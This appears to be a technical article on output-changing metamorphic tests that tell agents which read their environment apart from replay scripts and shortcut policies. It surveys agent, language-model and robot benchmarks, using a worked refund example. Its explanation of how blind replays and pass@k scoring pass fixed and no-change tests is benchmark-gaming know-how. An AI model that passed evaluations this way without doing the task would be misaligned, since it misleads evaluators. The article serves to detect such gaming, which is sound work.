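# Output-changing tests for AI agents: telling agents that read their environment from agents that repeat a memorized solution

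## What it means to change the state so that the right outcome changes

An output-changing test checks whether an AI agent acts on the data in front of it. The tester takes a task the agent can already do, edits the underlying data so that a different result is correct, and repeats the request. An agent that reads the data should produce the new result, while one that repeats a memorized solution, or follows an accidental hint that used to lead to the right result, will tend to produce the old one.

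The method is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since 1998 on programs whose output is hard to check. Language researchers developed similar tests around 2020. People who test agents have adopted metamorphic testing more recently, mostly in versions where the right result stays the same, and an agent can pass those by replaying an old solution.

### Agents, states and checkers

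An *agent* is a program that works toward a goal by repeatedly receiving an observation and taking an action until it stops. In most agents of current interest, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) picks the actions, which are calls to software tools. For example, a customer-service agent might look up a customer, list her orders and issue a refund. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is a *trajectory*.

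The *environment state* is the data that the agent can read and alter during the task, such as database rows, files, messages and application settings. An agent rarely sees all of it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for testing agents that learn by trial and error, defines an observation function that may leave out parts of the state. With a database, what the agent misses depends mostly on its own queries, since it sees only the rows it asks for. An agent that never queries an edited row cannot know about the edit, so the test also measures whether the agent queries the rows it should.

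A *task instance* consists of a request, a starting state and a *checker*, which is code that determines whether the result is correct. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, adds the set of available tools to this definition and has the checker compare the starting state with the final one. In the benchmark's travel tasks, for instance, the checker tests whether the reservation's status is "confirmed" and whether the passenger is the expected person. It doesn't evaluate the steps the agent took, so two agents can behave quite differently and both pass.

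The example throughout is a small task. A customer called Ana has four orders in a shop's database, and the agent receives this request: "Refund Ana's most recent delivered order above $100."

| Order | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| #1041 | $120 | delivered 3 March |
| #1058 | $140 | delivered 9 March |
| #1063 | $80 | delivered 12 March |
| #1070 | $210 | in transit, 14 March |

The right answer is #1058. Order #1070 is newer and more expensive but hasn't arrived, #1063 arrived later but cost too little, and #1041 has arrived and cost enough but came six days before #1058. In a sensible trajectory, the agent finds Ana's account, lists the orders, calls the refund tool on #1058 and reads the confirmation. The checker then confirms that #1058 is the only order with a refund.

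### Testing without knowing the answer

Most software testing assumes an *oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is correct, but often none exists. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a large network. Confirming that the path exists is easy, but confirming that no shorter one exists is very hard. They also noticed that testers discard useful information because they usually move on when a test succeeds. They proposed assuming that the program still has a bug despite the correct-looking output, and using the successful test to build the next one.

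Their simplest case is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Asked for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly returns position 6. If 25 is at position 6, then searches for the items just before and after it, 18 and 40, should return 5 and 7, but the program finds neither. Its code jumps two places past the middle when it should jump one, so it skips both numbers. It found 25 only because the jump happened to land there.

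The rule that connects the tests is a *metamorphic relation*: it states how the correct output must behave when the input changes in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program under test, the x's are two or more inputs, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is one between the outputs. If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. In one test, the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, and the second input was a paraphrase of the first. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to one wording and "entailment" to the other, so the tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

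A violation therefore proves a fault, provided that the relation holds for the inputs tested. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that swapping start and destination preserves the shortest distance in a network of two-way links but may not do so once some links run one way. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, an agent that refunds #1041 whatever is in the orders table satisfies every relation that requires a constant answer, but it is always wrong.

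### Relations that keep the outcome and relations that change it

The method is based on the question of how outputs should "change (or stay the same)" after a systematic change to the input (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). This gives two kinds of relation, those that require the output to change and those that require it to stay the same.

Under a *no-change relation*, or invariance relation, the correct outcome stays the same. For example, negating a number does not change its square. In the orders table, raising the price of #1063 from $80 to $90 leaves it below the $100 line, so #1058 is still the order to refund.

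Under an *output-changing relation*, a change of state alters the correct outcome in a known way. An output-changing edit to Ana's orders would make some other order the correct one. The general form is:

f(T(s)) = T′(f(s))

Here, s is the starting state, and f is the function that takes a state to the correct outcome for a fixed request. T is the edit to the state, and T′ ("T prime") is the corresponding change to the outcome. The left side, f(T(s)), is the correct outcome for the edited state, and the right side, T′(f(s)), is the original outcome after the corresponding change. Suppose that after the edit some order k is the one that fits Ana's request. Then f(s) is "refund #1058", T′ replaces #1058 with k, and both sides equal "refund k". In a no-change relation, T′ does nothing, so f(T(s)) = f(s).

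The equation holds by construction for correct behaviour. The test is to replace f with the agent and check whether the equation still holds.

Papers sometimes call such relations *equivariant*. The word has a stricter meaning in mathematics, where the same family of transformations has to act on inputs and outputs, as when rotating a photograph by ninety degrees rotates the outline of every object in it by ninety degrees. Testers only need to know T′. In practice, T′ often depends on the data as well as the old answer, because "#1058" alone isn't enough to work out which order comes next. Some useful relations are looser still and specify only the direction in which the output changes. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025), which is about agents that plan physical actions, gives the example of a function that always increases,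 so a larger input must give a larger output whatever the exact values are.

An output-changing test for an agent differs from the 1998 binary-search example in two ways. First, it changes the state, the equivalent of the list, and keeps the question the same. Chen and colleagues did consider tests that modify a database, and they advised allowing them during testing but never in production, which is still good advice for anyone planning to edit a shop's orders. Second, Chen and colleagues needed the relation because they had no right answer to check against. An agent task that comes with a checker already has a right answer for the original state, and the relation is used to derive the right answer for a new state.

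That doesn't solve the oracle problem for agents. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests on agents, calls the problem acute because often there is no single correct output, only a range of acceptable behaviours. The same agent on the same data may also take a different path on each run. So the equation above is unusable if "outcome" means the exact list of actions, and the tester has to decide what counts as the outcome.

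### Right actions and required end results

An agent's output includes the actions it takes and the end result, and an edit to the state can change what is right for one without changing what is right for the other.

Suppose the shop renumbers order #1058 as #2058 everywhere in its database. The right actions change, because the refund call must now use the number 2058, but the required end result doesn't. Ana should still get her $140 back for the order that arrived on 9 March. Suppose instead that an edit makes a different order the most recent delivered one above $100. Then both the refund call and the end result change, because the refund is now for a different purchase.

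| Edit to the orders | Right actions | Required end result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of #1063 rises from $80 to $90 | same | same |
| #1058 becomes #2058 | change | same |
| Another order becomes the one that qualifies | change | change |

The 1998 report already distinguishes the outcome from the path to it in its shortest-path example. Chen and colleagues reverse the start and the destination and expect the same distance, but note that the path may differ. This distinction is easy to overlook in Gross and colleagues' spaceship example, where the tester doubles the gravity and expects a landing agent to use more thrust. That is an output-changing relation on the actions, but the goal is still a safe landing.

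The level of action is easy to see in robots, because one can measure an arm's path. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which tests robots that take natural-language instructions and camera images as input, sorts its relations into two patterns. Under "Trajectory Consistency", a change such as adding an irrelevant object away from the planned path should barely affect the robot's movement. Under "Trajectory Variation", the movement should change in a predictable way. A robot fails if its path stays the same when it should change, or changes when it should stay the same. Relocating the target object would typically change the movement but not the goal (object in the bowl, say), as with the renumbered order.

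A database checker with the number 1058 written into it will fail a correct agent after the renumbering, so the checker has to identify the order by its other attributes. When an agent blindly repeats "refund #1058", the result differs between the two output-changing rows of the table. After the renumbering, the call returns an error because #1058 no longer exists, so the agent has a chance to look again. When a different order qualifies, #1058 still exists, so the refund goes through and the tool's reply gives no sign of a mistake.

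### Language models, 2020

Two papers from 2020 brought output-changing tests to language models, which at the time were mostly classifiers that assign a label to a piece of text.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool with three types of test. The first uses simple examples with known labels. The other two come from metamorphic testing and are called invariance tests, where an edit should not change the prediction, and directional expectation tests, where the prediction should move in a certain way or reach a certain label. In a directional expectation test, for instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, where failing meant the score rose by more than 0.1.

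Two of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests come close to directly comparing edits that preserve the right answer with edits that change it. In both tests, a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. When a name was changed in both questions, which left the right answer the same, two fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the time. When the name was changed in only one question, so that the two could no longer be duplicates, they failed 35.1% and 30.1% of the time. Both models scored about 91% on the ordinary test set. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two tests apply different pass criteria and the items may differ in difficulty, but both models failed about three times as often when the edit changed the right answer.

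*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses small edits to address gaps in datasets. Annotators fall into habits, so certain words appear only with certain labels, and a model can score well by learning these patterns. Experts edited test items slightly by hand, typically changing the correct label. In one item, changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. Because the edit is small, any accidental cue in the original is probably still there but now points to the wrong label.

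Changing the state so that the right outcome changes is nearly the reverse of making an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the model changes its answer although the right answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues wrote inputs where the right answer does change, and they did so without consulting any model's mistakes, to avoid biasing the edits toward one model's quirks.

They did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set with questions about numbers, the score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones. They also reported a stricter measure, *contrast consistency*, which counts a group of items only if the model gets the original and every edited version right. Contrast consistency was 39.0 on DROP and 77.8 on film reviews. It was only 17.3 on a grammar task that involved attaching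 phrases to the right word, because the parser almost never changed its decision when the content of the phrase changed.

To check whether the edited items were simply harder, members of the team who had not written them answered at least 100 items, before and after editing, in each of four datasets. On film reviews, their scores dropped by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so added difficulty explains little of the model's drop. On Quoref, a set of questions about who "he" or "she" refers to, their scores dropped by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so a good part of the model's drop may come from difficulty or noise.

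Gardner and colleagues also write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power," a limit that applies to agent tests too. A failure shows that the model's rule is wrong near that item, but a success can't show that the rule is right, because nobody can write out every nearby variation.

### Agents, 2025 and 2026

Metamorphic testing of language models has grown quickly since then. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies. Its definition covers edits that should "preserve—or predictably change" some property of the output. Some of the systems it describes use output-changing edits. Mortar, for instance, tests multi-turn dialogue with both context-preserving and context-altering edits. But most of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from 44 papers on language tasks expect equivalence.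 Many of the others require only a "difference", which is weaker than an output-changing relation because a model can satisfy it with any new answer, including a wrong one.

Tests of agents also mostly preserve the meaning of the problem. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tests reasoning agents with eight relations, of which seven preserve meaning and one, a control, alters it. Gupta's benchmark is more interesting because it scores agents by the state they leave behind. It defines an "action metamorphic relation" as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the task description and ψ gives the expected relation between end states. The agent may take different actions on the two versions as long as the end states match. The benchmark uses nine types of rewriting, including synonyms, reordered constraints, irrelevant additions and "tomorrow" in place of a date.

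Over 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, the success rate of agents running on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.88% (155 of 160 episodes) with the original wording to 88.12% (141 of 160) with the heavier of two levels of rewriting. The set of tasks is small, and each configuration was run only twice.

Gupta writes that ψ is the identity in most cases, meaning that the required end state does not change. The notation allows other choices of ψ, but it does not allow edits to the data, because φ maps one description to another and both versions of the task start from the same database.

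## How replayed solutions pass fixed tests and no-change tests

If a task starts from the same state every time, an agent can pass it by repeating actions that worked before, without reading the state. Many benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen start each task from one fixed state. In May 2026, researchers at Meta measured how well repetition alone performs on two of these benchmarks.

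### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a "replay agent". For each task, they saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful run by a frontier model (one of the strongest models available). The replay agent is a script of about 1 MB that repeats these actions in order. It takes no screenshots, so it continues with the same actions whether a click lands on the right button or on an empty part of the desktop.

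They ran the script on three benchmarks. OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, each starting from one saved snapshot of a virtual machine. MobileWorld has 201 tasks in Android apps, also with fixed snapshots. DigiWorld is the team's own set of 15 Android apps, in which the database, visual theme and starting screen can differ from run to run.

| Benchmark | Starting state | Frontier model | Replay script |
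|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | varies | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The recordings came from the frontier model, which was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld.

The OSWorld result is a tie, because half a point is about two of the 369 tasks and the checkers make more mistakes than that. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 OSWorld runs that the checkers had marked as failures and found 10 of the verdicts (17.5%) wrong. In eight, the agent had done the task, and in the other two the task was broken. The MobileWorld gap is larger, but it amounts to about eight tasks, because D'Oro and colleagues could run only 96 of the 201. The rest needed outside services for which they had no credentials, ran on unstable servers, or belonged to a shopping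 app with a faulty checker.

If a blind script scores as high as a frontier model, a high score on that benchmark can't show that an agent reads the screen. The frontier models weren't necessarily replaying solutions, though. The DigiWorld row suggests that Opus 4.6 mostly wasn't, since it solved 45.7% of the tasks there, where its own recordings were almost useless.

D'Oro and colleagues worry that a score from a fixed environment reflects both what an agent can do and how much of the evaluation it has already seen, directly or in its training data. Dong and colleagues describe some of the ways this exposure happens: public task instructions and reference files end up in training data, and developers reuse the logs of evaluation runs for training. An agent that stores its past successes could also replay one.

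Fixed starting states are common. D'Oro and colleagues rated ten benchmarks for screen-operating agents on whether they vary the environment in at least two independent ways. Only OpenApps got full marks. Four got partial credit for varying one thing, typically the details of the request. AndroidWorld, for example, fills in random names, phone numbers and dates. The other five don't deliberately vary anything. New details in the request stop a word-for-word replay, which would type the old name. But the surrounding data stays the same, so an agent that memorized a template with a blank for the name would still pass.

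### Why the script can beat its source

The script's expected score has an exact formula. Suppose the source model succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, and the tester records k independent attempts. The script has something to replay if at least one attempt succeeded. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the chance of having a successful recording is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The next step needs two assumptions: the task always starts from the same state, and the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under these assumptions a recording that succeeded once will succeed every time, so the expression above is also the script's chance of passing task i. Averaging over all N tasks gives its expected score:

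(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k

*Pass@k*, a common metric, is the expected share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Reporting it for a fixed, deterministic benchmark is therefore the same as reporting the score of a blind replay script.

Suppose the model solves a task with probability p = 0.7 and the tester records k = 3 attempts. All three attempts fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the script passes with probability 0.973, compared with 0.7 for the model. The randomness is all in the recording phase, because once the tester has a successful recording, the script never fails that task.

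The gain comes from tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks with success probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the model's expected score is 0.47. With k = 3, the script's chances are 0.999, 0.875 and 0, and its expected score is 0.62. Most of the gain is on the middle task. There is none on the last, because the tester never gets a successful run to record. D'Oro and colleagues found that on DigiWorld the model's success rate was 0% on about 68% of the configurations they ran and 100% on most of the others. If OSWorld's tasks split in a similar way, the script had little to gain there, which may be why it only tied.

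If every task has a nonzero chance of success, the script's expected score approaches 100% as k grows. A model that succeeds on a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Pass@k makes sense for code generation, which it was designed for, because the evaluator runs each of the k sampled programs in isolation and keeps one that passes, so the failed programs do no harm. An agent's failed attempts, however, change the state. If an agent refunds the wrong order for Ana (#1070) on its first attempt and the right one (#1058) on its second, it has solved the task under pass@2, but the shop has paid out $350 instead of $140.

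### What broke the replay on DigiWorld

On DigiWorld, the script passed only simple navigation tasks, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the right button is always in the same place. It failed almost all tasks that depend on the data, such as filtering or searching.

The fall to 6.9% may not be due only to output-changing edits, because DigiWorld varied the data, the theme and the starting screen together, and any of them can break a recorded click. Themes differ in fonts and layout density, for example, so a new theme can push a button down the screen and leave the recorded tap on empty space. If the app opens on the settings page, the first tap hits the wrong thing, which throws off every later tap. In both cases the right outcome is the same as before. The fall shows that recorded screen positions are fragile, but not how much of it came from changes in the right outcome.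 Measuring that would require changing only the data while keeping the theme and starting screen fixed.

This matters because a slightly better replay would keep working after the other two changes. If the script found buttons by their labels and stored the steps as "open Ana's account, open the refund form, enter 1058", a new theme would no longer break it, and with a little more code, neither would a new starting screen. It would still refund #1058 whatever the orders table contained.

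### Which edits a replay survives

A no-change edit by definition leaves the outcome of a correct recorded run correct. A replay therefore passes every no-change test in which its recorded actions still produce that outcome. Adding more tests of this kind doesn't help detect the replay, because it passes those too.

After an output-changing edit, the correct outcome is no longer o, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces the same outcome in both versions must be wrong in at least one of them, however it stored its solution. The only condition is that no outcome is acceptable in both versions. A loose request such as "refund one of Ana's delivered orders" would violate this condition, because refunding #1058 could be right before and after the edit.

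Ana's orders show how the two kinds of test differ. Suppose the shop's software has two pages. Her account page lists all four orders, newest first, which puts #1058 in the third row. The refunds page lists only delivered orders, most expensive first, which puts #1058 at the top. Four policies all handle the original task correctly:

- The first is a replay by order number, which refunds #1058 every time.
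- The second is a replay by screen position, which clicks the third row of the account page.
- The third relies on a shortcut cue. It opens the refunds page and refunds whatever is in the first row.
- The fourth reads the orders and applies the conditions in the request.

The tester then tries three edits. The first rewords the request as "Ana wants her money back for the last order over $100 that reached her." The second adds an irrelevant order, #1082, which costs $60 and is still in transit. The third raises the price of #1063 from $80 to $130, making it the most recent delivered order above $100.

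| Policy | Reworded request | Irrelevant order added | #1063 now costs $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct order* | *#1058* | *#1058* | *#1063* |
| Replay by order number | #1058, pass | #1058, pass | #1058, fail |
| Replay by screen position | #1058, pass | #1063, fail | #1058, fail |
| First-row shortcut | #1058, pass | #1058, pass | #1058, fail |
| Reader | #1058, pass | #1058, pass | #1063, pass |

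Rewording the request exposes none of the three faulty policies, because none of them uses the request. Adding an order exposes one of them. The added order is the newest, so it moves every other row on the account page down by one, and the recorded click lands on #1063. No-change tests can therefore expose a replay, as DigiWorld's themes presumably did, but only if the edit changes whatever the replay uses to find its target. Renumbering #1058 would likewise expose only the policy that finds the order by its number. A tester who relies on such edits has to guess how the solution was stored, while the price change exposes all three policies without that guess.

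The new price has to be chosen carefully, though. If #1063 had gone up to $180 instead, it would have moved to the top of the refunds page, and the first-row shortcut would have refunded the right order just because it was in the first row. An output-changing edit always catches a policy whose outcome doesn't depend on the state, but it catches a policy that depends on the wrong feature of the state only if that feature no longer points to the right answer after the edit.

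A replay script can even score higher on no-change tests than an agent that reads its environment. Suppose the reading agent succeeds 70% of the time on each version, independently. It gets both versions of a pair right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A script made from three recorded attempts by the same agent gets both right with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, as long as its actions still work. On an output-changing pair of equal difficulty, the agent still scores 0.49 and the script scores zero. In Gupta's benchmark, the agents' success rate fell by almost nine points under heavier rewording. A working replay script never reads the request, so its success rate would not have fallen, and it would have ranked first on stability alone.

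### Robots that repeat their training motions

The fullest evidence of policies that behave this way comes from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. LIBERO comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Developers usually train on these and then test on the same tasks, with the objects shifted too slightly for a viewer to notice. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time in these tests.

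Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, edited the scenes and instructions given to a robot arm. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they moved the bottle, the arm went to the old place. When they replaced the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing. In all four cases the trajectories "remained nearly unchanged".

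Moving the bottle is like renumbering an order, because it changes the correct actions but not the required result. Removing or replacing the bottle changes the required result too, because the arm can no longer carry out the instruction and should leave the basket empty. The closest equivalent in the shop would be to delete all of Ana's delivered orders, so that an agent that reads the table would have nothing to refund. The evidence is qualitative, as Zhou and colleagues describe and picture individual runs.

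Their benchmark is more systematic. It applies several kinds of edit to LIBERO's tasks and runs each edited task 50 times. Two kinds are no-change edits under which the old motion still works: new colours, textures or sizes for the objects, and paraphrases of the instruction. Another kind swaps the positions of objects. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, a preprint from the company ragento.ai that presents a new robot model, reproduce the benchmark's public leaderboard. Averaged over its four groups of tasks, the success rates are:

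| Model | Restyled objects or reworded instruction | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% |
| MolmoAct | 81% | 2% |
| NORA | 78% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 88% | 1% |

The first column alone makes these models look robust. Zhou and colleagues call this "illusory robustness" and attribute most of it to overfitting, meaning the models fit their training examples too closely to cope with anything else. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark's overall score also hides the problem, because it averages over all kinds of edit. OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall although it solved none of the tasks with swapped positions or new goals.

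*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) makes the same point about restyled objects and reworded instructions, calling these edits "spuriously forgiving" because a policy can score well on them by replaying nearly the same movements. For example, in the paper's own runs, a model called VLA-Adapter succeeded on 75% to 99% of the reworded tasks, depending on the group, but on none of the tasks with swapped positions.

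*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about LIBERO's tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success. This could mean that the models understood paraphrases well, picked out a few keywords, or hardly used the instruction. To find out which, the researchers gave the models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a strong model, did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, and dropped sharply only on the long tasks. The researchers then changed the goal, for instance from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the checker to match. Success fell nearly to zero and the arm tended to do the original task, so the stability under rewording came largely from ignoring the instruction.

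That is a persuasive demonstration of what a no-change test can miss, but it is not an output-changing test in the sense used here, because it changes the request and leaves the scene the same. Changing the request and changing the scene reveal different failures. A script with one recording for the soup and another for the sauce would pass when the request changes without looking at the table, while a policy that looks carefully at the table but ignores the request would fail.

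Another experiment by Fei and colleagues does edit the state. They changed the layout either by adding irrelevant objects or by moving the target object. Five of the models, including π0, did only slightly worse when objects were added but much worse when the target was moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where objects usually are and don't reliably recognize them elsewhere. Similarly, the replay by order number in the shop still works after someone adds an order but fails once someone renumbers the order it was meant to refund.

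*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (ICML 2026) introduces another benchmark, LIBERO-Gen. It reports that high-scoring models show "spurious invariance to semantic changes" but are extremely brittle under trivial changes to the environment. One would expect both failures from a model that replays stored motions, though the abstract calls the combination paradoxical. A stored motion stays the same when the meaning of the task changes, and it misses when a small edit moves the target object. On tests that recombine familiar elements, the best model, π0.5, succeeded 64.0% of the time on spatial recombinations and 21.2% of the time on task recombinations.

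### Harder motions, a wrong instruction and newer models

The most general weakness in the robot evidence is that a moved object may require a harder movement. An arm that fails after the bottle is moved may have located it correctly but been unable to reach it.

Part of LIBERO-PRO has exactly this problem. Its files include ten extra sets of tasks in which the target object starts 7 to 35 cm away from its usual place along one of two directions. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 and their own model, RageVLA, on all of them, with 200 runs per set. At 35 cm in one direction, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. At 35 cm in the other, the files put the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth task would not load. No policy can pass those. In the first direction, though, every run up to 28 cm was feasible:

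| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

RageVLA's results show that the movements are possible. They don't show why π0.5 failed, because RageVLA had trained on 132,610 generated demonstrations, almost all with the objects in new places. π0.5 may have failed to detect the new position, or it may have lacked practice in reaching there, or both.

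The same figures also count against the strongest version of the memorization claim, which Zhou and colleagues call "rote recall". A model that only replayed a motion would fail as soon as the bottle had moved by more than the gripper's opening. At 14 cm, π0.5 still succeeded more often than not, so it must be adjusting to what the camera shows, at least near the familiar position. "Rote recall" fits OpenVLA and π0 better, because their success rates dropped to zero beyond about that distance in Zhou and colleagues' own test.

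Where the arm goes is better evidence of why it failed than the success rate is. An arm that reaches for the new position and fumbles has a motor problem, while an arm that reaches for the old position is not using the new one. Zhou and colleagues report that arms reach for the old position even after small shifts. Telling these causes apart is a much less serious difficulty for agents that work with a database, because refunding #1063 takes the same kind of call as refunding #1058.

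Singh and Kanjilal also tested directly whether their model, RageVLA, uses the object positions it receives. RageVLA works from camera images and a list of detected objects with their coordinates. The test gave each object in the list the coordinates of the next one and left the images alone. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a replayed motion would have worked best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, as expected of a model that acts on the listed positions. The numbers come from the model's own developers and a single training run. This method usefully complements an output-changing test because it changes what the agent is told without changing the world.

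The second weak point is a fault in LIBERO-PRO's "task" perturbation, which is supposed to give the robot a new goal in a familiar scene by editing the request, as Fei and colleagues' goal change does. Singh and Kanjilal explain, citing discussions on the benchmark's code repository, that the software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which the perturbation doesn't change. With the usual code for running the tests, the robot therefore receives the old instruction while the checker tests for the new goal, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would score close to zero. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition contains the same mismatch, since it changes only the success condition and keeps the instruction and the scene.

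Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each model on the leaderboard had received. The leaderboard lists π0.5 at a mean of about 1% on this perturbation, but an independent rerun that they cite got 26% with the right instruction, and Wu and colleagues measured 24.8%. The published near-zero is therefore probably wrong for π0.5, though about 25% is still far below the 90% or more on the original tasks. The same rerun found that π0.5 still scored 96% on reworded instructions when the robot did receive the new wording, so that half of the comparison still holds.

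This fault is a risk for anyone who builds pairs of tests, because a mismatch between the request and the checker looks exactly like an agent repeating its old solution. It also produces the dramatic result the tester hoped for.

Finally, most of the models on the leaderboard date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, reported on a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that they had trained on simulated robot tasks by trial and error, without demonstrations. The model looks at the camera images, reasons in text and then outputs the next position for the gripper. They compared it with π0.5, using other groups' published results for the latter:

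| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

π0.5 led by 22.5 points on the original tasks and also led on both no-change edits, the restyled objects and the reworded instructions, but it fell behind when the positions were swapped. Tang and colleagues conclude that π0.5 handles an edit when its trained movement still works but fails when the task needs a different one. They also report 57.4% against 0.75% on the task perturbation, but the 0.75% is the doubtful leaderboard figure, so the real gap is probably much smaller. Singh and Kanjilal's model averages 59% on swapped positions. Both groups largely overcame replay by changing how they trained their models, so it is not an inevitable weakness of robot models.

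Tang and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 80.6% and 76.2% on the original LIBERO tasks at their highest reasoning settings. These scores don't show how the two models respond when the scene changes.

### Editing the starting data of a language-model agent

The rates measured for the robot models don't carry over to language-model agents, because the robot models had trained on 50 demonstrations of the same tasks they were tested on and so had specific solutions to repeat. The closest counterpart would be a language model trained on successful runs of the benchmark. A general-purpose model that has never encountered the shop's software has no stored solution for Ana's refund, although it may still follow a shortcut cue.

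D'Oro and colleagues come close to running the experiment that would settle the question for language-model agents. Besides the replay comparison, they built matched pairs of DigiWorld configurations that differ in only one respect. In one set of pairs, the task, theme and starting screen are the same but the app's database is different. Some of these database changes alter the correct outcome. For the request "find the most recent transaction", the correct amount and date are different in each database, and the benchmark looks up the right answer in the loaded database. Of DigiWorld's 387 task templates, 150 are requests for information like this one, and the other 237 require the agent to change something in the app.

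For each pair, D'Oro and colleagues took the difference between the agent's two success rates, ignored its sign, and averaged the results. For Claude the averages were:

| What differs within the pair | Mean difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| Details of the request | 0.186 |
| Database | 0.171 |
| Visual theme | 0.161 |
| Starting screen | 0.144 |

The theme can serve as a rough control, since a new colour scheme never changes which transaction is the most recent. Changing the database moved Claude's success rate only slightly more than changing the theme did. The database had the larger effect in eight of the 15 apps, and the theme did in the other seven. If Claude had been relying heavily on memorized answers, the database would probably have mattered much more, so these results are mild evidence that Claude was reading its environment.

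They are weak evidence, though, because the comparison was designed to measure instability. The averages ignore the sign of each difference, so they don't show whether success went up or down. Part of each average is also due to chance. If an agent solves a task half the time, its success rates in two batches of 20 runs on the same configuration will differ by about 0.13 on average. Replacing a whole database changes the difficulty too, since finding a person among 50 contacts takes more work than finding one among three. Finally, DigiWorld was new when Claude ran on it, so neither database in a pair was a familiar original for which the model could have memorized a solution.

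The averages also combine pairs in which the correct outcome changed with pairs in which it did not. "Send $50 to Alice" requires the same payment whether the app holds three contacts or 50, but a task about the most recent transaction has a different correct outcome in each database. Separating the two groups and counting how often the agent's wrong answer was correct for the other database would bring this analysis much closer to an output-changing test.

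## Choosing which part of the state to change

As the two price rises for #1063 showed, the choice of edit determines which faulty agents an output-changing test can catch. Before running any agent, a tester can find the shortcuts the test would miss by working out what result each suspected shortcut would produce after the edit.

### Separating the right answer from the shortcuts

The first step is to list everything the correct answer depends on. For text datasets, Gardner and colleagues recommend that the builders first write down the phenomena the dataset is meant to test, then edit items according to that list. Ana's refund depends on the customer, on each order's status, amount and delivery date, and on whether the shop has already refunded the order, which the request doesn't mention.

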